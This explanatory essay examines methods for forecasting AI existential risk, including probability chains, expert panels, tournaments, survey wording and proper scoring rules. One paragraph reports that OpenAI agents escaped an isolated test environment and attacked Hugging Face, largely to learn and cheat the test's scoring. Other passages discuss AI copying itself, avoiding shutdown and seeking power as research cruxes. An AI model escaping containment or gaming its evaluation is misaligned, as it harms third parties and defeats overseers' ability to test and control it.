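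The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about Carlsmith's six steps, and he described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their medians in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. When asked directly for the chance that all six would happen, they gave 1%. The gap is some evidence for the critics' objection but doesn't prove it, because the six medians can come from different people and their product need not match anyone's opinion.

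Carlsmith replies that short chains are also biased, since a single question can hide how many separate things must go wrong. He also rewrote his argument in three steps, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got nearly the same answer, 4.6%. This agreement is weak support, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

Another criticism is that Carlsmith's chain treats safety as the default, since humanity is safe if any one of six things fails to happen. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, would rather ask what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that requires four achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity has only a 41% chance of success. A forecaster who avoids extreme numbers will overstate the danger with this chain rather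 than understate it. In a discussion described in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but they recommended balancing it with a chain of the opposite kind, because switching would replace one bias with another. This is good advice, and a forecaster who gets very different estimates of the risk from the two chains shouldn't put much trust in either.

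Even a biased chain can show where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, with a combined chance of 42% against his 21%. After the fourth step the two were close, at 10.4% and 13.5%. Nearly all the difference between their final estimates comes from the last two steps. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, and Carlsmith gave 40%. They also gave only 40% to the last step, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. More evidence that powerful AI is coming would therefore do little to reduce the difference, but evidence about whether people could regain control after a disaster might reduce it much more.

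### When each step is a range

Carlsmith's calculation uses one probability for each step, though a person may think anything from 10% to 90% is reasonable. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that a low overall risk is more likely once this uncertainty is included. A very low probability at one step makes the whole product low, and high probabilities at other steps can't offset it because none can exceed 100%.

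Bates asked 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk about a similar chain without the 2070 deadline. A program picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a kind of average that gives a lot of weight to very low results, while the ordinary average of the same products was about 9.6%.

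If the chance of each step is uncertain, the forecaster should use the average of the possible overall probabilities rather than the median. Suppose there are two independent steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their average is 25%, which is what a forecaster would get by calling each step 50% and multiplying. Uncertainty about independent steps therefore leaves the overall probability unchanged, though it does affect what the forecaster should expect to learn. Further research would probably cut the 25% to 9% or less, but one time in four it would raise it to 81%.

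The probabilities of the steps may also rise and fall together. If two steps are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average is 41%. Picking an answer at random for each step ignores this correlation, because it combines one person's optimism about the third step with another's pessimism about the fourth. When Bates instead multiplied each person's own answers, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Someone who gives every simulated result equal weight should forecast the average, even though the essay is right that the typical result of a chain can be far below it.

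### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

A scenario forecast divides the future by one large uncertainty and asks for the risk in each part. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2% and 10% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 come from such a forecast, in the ninth wave (May and June 2026) of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The median expert also gave figures for 2030 and 2050:

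| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Nine-tenths of the risk in the rapid scenario comes after 2030. The slow scenario describes only the years up to 2030, so progress could still be fast after that. In the previous wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050. The 2% figure is therefore not a forecast for a century without very capable AI.

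The panel also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, with a median of 15% in the rapid scenario. The institute divided each expert's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. In the slow scenario, if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, and other causes account for 4.7%. Subtracting the AI risk from the total in the rapid scenario leaves 5%. By this rough calculation, the experts expect rapid progress to add AI catastrophes without making other catastrophes much more or less likely. The shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters thought AI would play a part in almost any disaster, while some saw large, separate risks from other causes.

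The median expert put the chance of the smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if the event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. For the experts, that means an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

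Superforecasters gave extinction a much lower chance than specialists did, but gave a slightly higher chance on this question. They evidently think AI could cause harm but doubt that the harm would grow into a catastrophe. The superforecasters in the 2023 exercise disagreed with Carlsmith on the same point.

### From scenarios to one forecast

An overall forecast weights the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, weights of 75% on slow progress and 25% on rapid progress would give the earlier figure of 4% by 2100, along with 2% by 2050 and 0.31% by 2030. Rapid progress accounts for 2.5 of the 4 percentage points by 2100 and about four-fifths of the risk by 2030, so the forecast depends more on the weight given to rapid progress when the deadline is nearer.

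But LEAP's scenarios also include a moderate one. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for the middle. The ninth-wave summary gives no risk for that scenario. If the risk there is m, the total by 2100 is

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m = 2.9% + 0.49m.

The total is 3.8% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 7.8% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

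The weights are uncertain too. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that the question made people choose among three fixed descriptions. The rapid one includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, beats any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. A future in which AI beats the engineers but can't write the novels still has to be counted under one of the three, so 23% is at most the weight on futures closer to the rapid description than to the other two. The 23% also dates from 2025, and progress has been fast since. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. In early May, before the survey had closed, a test measured one model at 3.1 hours.

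Combining medians can also mislead, as in this invented panel of three:

| Expert | Weight on rapid | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 5% | 26.0% |
| Median | 25% | 10% | 2% | 2.0% |

Weighting the two median risks by the median weight gives 4%, twice the median of the experts' overall risks. The surveyor can avoid this discrepancy by asking the same people for both the weights and the risks, calculating each person's overall risk, and then taking the median.

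Rivalry between states could even explain the whole gap between the two scenarios. Suppose that catastrophe happens only when great powers are fierce rivals, and that its chance is then 12.5% however fast AI develops. If such rivalry exists in 80% of the futures with rapid progress and 16% of those with slow progress, the risks are 10% and 2%, matching the panel's figures. In that case, slowing AI without reducing the rivalry would not lower the risk. In the actual survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, so speed probably causes some of the gap. The institute claims only that the scenarios "partially" identify the added risk. To forecast a policy's effect, researchers should ask respondents what the policy would cause, as in the second round of the 2024 survey of nuclear specialists.

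### Conditional trees

Forecasts for 2100 are more useful if people can tell before then which ones are doing better. One way is to look for early events that would change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a method that produces simplified Bayesian networks. A full Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects, plus the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. It keeps the links between steps that are lost when people carelessly multiply the steps' probabilities together, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A conditional tree keeps only a few informative events.

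The researchers first interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

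One way to measure how useful an event is to watch is by the expected size of the change in the forecast. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 3%. One event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 9%, while its absence would lower it to 1.5%. The expected change is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4 percentage points. A second event would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Its expected change is about 0.11 points, so the first event is about twenty times as useful to watch.

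McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure, the value of information, and reported it as a percentage of the maximum possible. The five best questions from the interviews were:

| Event | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes, movement or other basic freedoms | 2030 | 3.55% |
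| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

For comparison, the researchers took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and the best of these scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The platform questions were more often about the pace of AI progress and less often about concrete harm, so popularity is a poor guide to which questions would give early evidence about extinction.

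Even the highest-scoring question would give these forecasters only about 6% of the information they could gain. It is also a poor early warning, because many people would already be dead by the time it resolved "yes". The second question is more practical. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or kept 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

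The rankings rest on quick answers from eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk. The specialists, who were much more worried, also valued questions about alignment, or whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A larger group can now try the method on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative events and collects one forecast if each event happens and another if it doesn't. Another limitation is that the scores measure how far people expect to change their minds, but they may not change them as much as they expect. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this from 2030, when the first questions reach their deadlines.

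## Asking experts and skilled forecasters

Chains, scenarios and conditional trees all need probabilities that people estimate by judgment. Most researchers who collect these estimates follow a procedure like the Delphi study's.

Organisers begin by choosing a panel. It should include both subject experts and people with a record of estimating probabilities accurately, because few people have both skills. The organisers should also record whom they invited and who declined. If they rely on volunteers, the panel may consist of people who were already worried.

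Each member then answers alone and writes down their reasons. Working alone prevents the first or most senior speaker from setting the number for everyone. Suppose five people privately put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 20%, a median of 3%. If the person at 20% speaks first and the other four move halfway towards that figure, the median rises to 11.5% before anyone has given an argument. The written reasons also show who has misunderstood the question.

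Next, the members read and criticise one another's reasons, often without knowing who wrote them. This spreads facts that only one member knew, and anonymity stops members from accepting a weak argument because its author is famous. Finally, everyone answers again in private, so that people who remain unconvinced can say so. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the anonymous rounds of the Delphi study reveal genuine disagreement and limit the pressure to conform. Organisers should publish both the first and the revised answers, because readers need both to see whether the discussion changed anything. Answers that move closer together are not necessarily more accurate, since a discussion can lead everyone to the same mistake.

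### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute extended this procedure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. (Hadshar gives these two counts the other way round, but the results in the same summary include answers from 88 superforecasters.)

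The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, so each group could pool its knowledge before the third stage, when the teams were mixed. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons and could respond to them.

Karger and colleagues had argued earlier in 2022 that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers therefore based prizes on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

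The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In rows about a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that subject. Only about thirty AI specialists answered the questions on AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
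| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would kill nearly everyone. That chance is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI specialists. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. But the same division gives less than 2% for a nuclear catastrophe, so they considered an AI catastrophe about ten times more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

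Each team summarized its members' arguments. Members with low forecasts argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from working so hard to kill them. They also expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems. Members with high forecasts thought governments and companies would be tempted to hand those systems over to AI because of its efficiency. They added that an AI might improve itself until it could attack in ways nobody had prepared for, and that it might need to succeed only once.

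People who thought catastrophe was unlikely still cared about preventing it. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for specialists, a ninefold difference. Under the assumption, the medians were 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100, a sixfold difference, and 3% and 7% for extinction by 2200. A large part of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

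These answers also help a reader update the old forecasts. The overall risk must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by 1%, so someone who held both of the superforecasters' figures could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. A reader who accepts the 1% but now gives AGI by 2070 an 80% chance should put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.8% or more.

### Why so few people changed their minds

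Few participants changed their minds in four months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, since each side had met well-informed people who disagreed. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result would soon embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long range.

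The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weaker support than it looks, because someone who sincerely thinks that AI becomes dangerous only when it far surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. It is harder to explain with that belief why someone would overestimate other people's worry.

The groups may also have disagreed about danger in general more than about AI. Participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. For extinction, the specialists' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and, similarly, 7.4 times for nuclear weapons. The institute describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. If someone's forecast rests on a general sense of how fragile the world is, months of argument about AI might not change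 it.

There was also less debate than the four-month length suggests. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one person cited drop-out rates of 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts. Applied to the 169 participants, those rates would leave about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single first forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Their team was a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted live calls instead of written comments. These are a few people's memories, but they make the lack of movement in the forecasts less surprising.

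The experts were also not representative of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats human extinction as one of the most important problems to work on. The Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on the shorter-term questions that had closed by mid-2025.

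### Sceptics and worried experts working together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts or forecasters are in general.

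Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of this study, not a second test of the method.

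The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions they could settle by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between opponents' forecasts, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

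Measuring the gap in percentage points makes it look especially hard to close. Even if the sceptics' estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the twenty-point gap would shrink by only about one point. On this measure, the gap can shrink substantially only if the concerned group becomes less worried or the sceptics come to think catastrophe dozens of times more likely.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group learned most from questions about alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal new technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which feature heavily in public debate, were not strong cruxes.

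Something close to what the sceptics asked for happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them and to cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A sceptic could fairly answer that escaping from a test and cheating on it are different from copying oneself or resisting shutdown.

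The groups disagreed more deeply about what would happen after AI became very capable. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But when the institute asked for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This helps explain why their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer together than their forecasts for 2100.

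The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be even for a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group compared AI to a more capable species, citing the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many logical steps. That rule is sensible for most forecasts, but someone who applied it strictly would ignore any unprecedented danger until it appeared.

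Opponents in other fields do not often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars on whether adversarial collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually test their disagreement by running an experiment together, which is not possible with forecasts of extinction.

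Both groups also found the question of whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk highly informative. Following well-informed colleagues can be reasonable, but it means that twenty experts from one community may hold far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

### Who is on the panel

Surveys of AI researchers don't rely on a few dozen hand-picked people, but their results depend on who replies. For its latest survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake, according to Portfolio. The mean probability given to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 18.3%, well above the median of 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. About 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance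 of at least 10%, and 26% gave them at least 25%.

A low response rate matters only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer. If x is their share among all researchers, their share among respondents is 2x / (2x + 1 - x). Setting this equal to the survey's 51% gives x = 34%, so the median of all researchers would be below 10%. The survey probably also includes too few people from the companies building the most advanced models, since those companies now publish less at the six venues.

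*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI researchers, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. An organiser could instead ask people who work on safety, but most of them chose that work because they believed the risk was high.

In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before attending the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The 25% should not be listed as an estimate of extinction from AI, because the question covered every cause and combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance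 of disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad.

People who attend talks about AI risk are also a self-selected group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was near 50% before the talk. Afterwards, it was 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys. The question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, which should also raise the estimates.

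| Panel | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | Near 50% |
| The same audience after the talk | The same | 70% |

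Experts can disagree widely even when they are asked about the same outcome. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about AI causing extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the chance at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give any number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A survey that reports only a median leaves out that third group, so it helps to know how many people declined to answer.

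### How the question is worded

AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, but it still finds that apparently unimportant changes in framing alter the results. In 2022 it asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group a narrower question, how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so a consistent person could not give the narrower question the higher probability. But different people answered the two questions, and many answers were near the boundary between 5% and 10%, so a small difference between the groups may have been enough to produce the gap.

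The next survey added a version of the question with a hundred-year limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the version. A journalist could therefore report that either most or a minority of the researchers surveyed gave such a chance, depending on which version they cited.

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, was 2116. In the latest survey the two dates were 2042 and 2098. The dates also depend on whether people supply the year or the probability. In 2023, researchers who named the year by which the first event would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those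 who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A forecaster who uses one of these dates for the first step of a chain could get a very different total by choosing the other version of the question.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking researchers for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea. There is some evidence that mentioning a cause affects people's answers. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), few Americans name AI when asked an open question about what might cause extinction. When asked directly about the chance of AI causing it by 2100, they gave a median estimate of around 15%, though the most common answer was only about 1%. Leaving a cause out of the question would not solve this, because people also overlook real dangers that nobody mentions.

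Earlier questions in a poll can influence answers to later ones. YouGov compared two American polls on what might end humanity. In one, people had already answered questions about AI surpassing human intelligence and about pausing AI research. In the other, they considered AI alongside eight other possible causes. Any difference between the results could come from the order of the questions, the list of causes or a real change of opinion.

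### Percentages and odds

Changing the format of the answer had the largest effect. When the tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

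| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% in one format and "1 in 10 million" in the other without calculating either. Whole percentages make 1% look like the lowest serious answer, and examples such as the newborn president make tiny probabilities look normal. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

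Neither set of answers deserves much trust. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a 1 in 1.3 million chance over 78 years. That is more than ten times the 1 in 15 million chance that the public gave to extinction from all causes combined. Such an impact might leave survivors, but the comparison suggests that people had not thought through what their answer meant.

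It is unclear how much the answer format affects experts' estimates. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. One reader objected that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the format changed the AI specialists' 3% by even a factor of a hundred, it would matter far more than their disagreement with the superforecasters. The organisers could settle much of this question by giving each half of an expert panel a different format with the same examples.

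### When a percentage counts people

Many surveys report the share of people who hold an opinion, not the probability that the opinion is right. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, nearly two-thirds thought it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%, but someone who gives 10% still sees a 90% chance of no catastrophe.

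The same mistake is common with polls about war. Suppose 45% of respondents expect a world war within ten years. If they each put the chance at 55% and everyone else puts it at 5%, the average forecast is 27.5%. If they each put it at 90% and everyone else puts it at 40%, the average is 62.5%. The poll result is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to ask each person for one.

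## Rewarding honest forecasts before the outcome is known

Experts lose nothing by giving a survey a careless or exaggerated probability. Tournament organisers try to prevent such answers by paying for accuracy, but that works only if forecasters expect to earn the most by giving their honest probability.

### Scores that reward honesty

Some obvious scoring formulas reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. When forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, someone who honestly says 1/6 expects (1/6 × 1/6) + (5/6 × 5/6) = 0.72 points. They would expect 0.83 points if they said 0% instead.

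The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = q(1 - q) + (p - q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 - q), and (p - q)² is zero only if p equals q. An honest forecast therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, and any other forecast raises it by (p - q)².

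The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better. The expected score is

q ln p + (1 - q) ln(1 - p).

As p rises, this changes at the rate q/p - (1 - q)/(1 - p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the best answer is again q. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that all the platform's scores are based on this formula, and shows that for the die an honest 17% beats both 5% and 30%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if the true probability earns the best expected score.

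Proper scores work well when results are frequent. MacKay (2025) introduces them in *Who has the best probabilities?* through his university department's football forecasting contests, where everyone gives probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. A World Cup produces dozens of results within weeks, and none of the three outcomes is rare.

### Why small probabilities escape

The cost of a dishonest or mistaken answer is the difference between its expected score and that of the true probability:

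| True probability | Stated probability | Cost in Brier score | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

On average, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gives 0.1% for a 1% risk less than a hundredth as much as one who gives 60% for a coin toss. The log score penalizes the first forecaster about two-thirds as much as the second. If the event is a disaster, the first error is far more serious, so the log score is the better choice for catastrophe forecasts.

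The Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently. Suppose that one of a hundred comparable events happens. A forecaster who said 0% every time has an average Brier score of 0.0100, slightly better than the 0.0103 of someone who said 3% every time. The log score favours the second forecaster, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to an event that happened. Organisers can avoid infinite penalties by refusing forecasts below, say, 0.1%, but then forecasters who believe the risk is smaller can't report their true estimate.

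Neither score solves the problem that a forecast can be graded only if someone survives to grade it. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0.1% when the risk is 1% scores 0.009 better than an honest forecaster if the event doesn't happen and 2.3 worse if it does, but if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to record the worse score.

Even for survivable events, testing a low forecast against outcomes takes a long time. If each of n independent events has a 1% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An organiser therefore needs about 300 comparable questions without a single event to reject a 1% forecast as too high at the usual 5% significance level. Rejecting a 0.1% forecast takes about 3,000. Asking 300 questions about AI accidents in one year would not be enough, because one safe or disastrous development could decide many of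 them together.

### Predicting another team's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a way to score people against the forecasts of other skilled people when the outcome isn't yet known. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person then predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. Everyone can learn their score as soon as both teams have answered.

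The method assumes that forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth. Their best estimate of the truth is then also their best guess at the other team's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the teams' Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without communicating.

Forecasters could also converge on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They would win if they all said zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can win only by saying 500 million. A tournament on AI today has an extra problem because the medians from 2022 are public. A forecaster who expects the other team to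 repeat the median of 0.38% can write 0.38% too and do no research.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures, COVID-19 cases and the number of earthquakes. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by getting closest to the actual outcomes, and another by getting closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives the median error on a scale where lower is better:

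| Group | Error in the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for matching outcomes | -0.53 | -0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | -0.52 | -0.51 |
| Not paid for accuracy | -0.34 | -0.32 |
| Superforecasters | -0.87 | -0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved central estimates nearly as much as ordinary scoring did. It improved forecasts of the full range, which includes each person's guesses at unusually high and low values, about two-thirds as much, and the difference was statistically significant. The second result matters more for catastrophes, which lie at the edge of the range. Both tasks were much easier than forecasting extinction, because participants received a link to past data for every question and forecast less than four weeks ahead.

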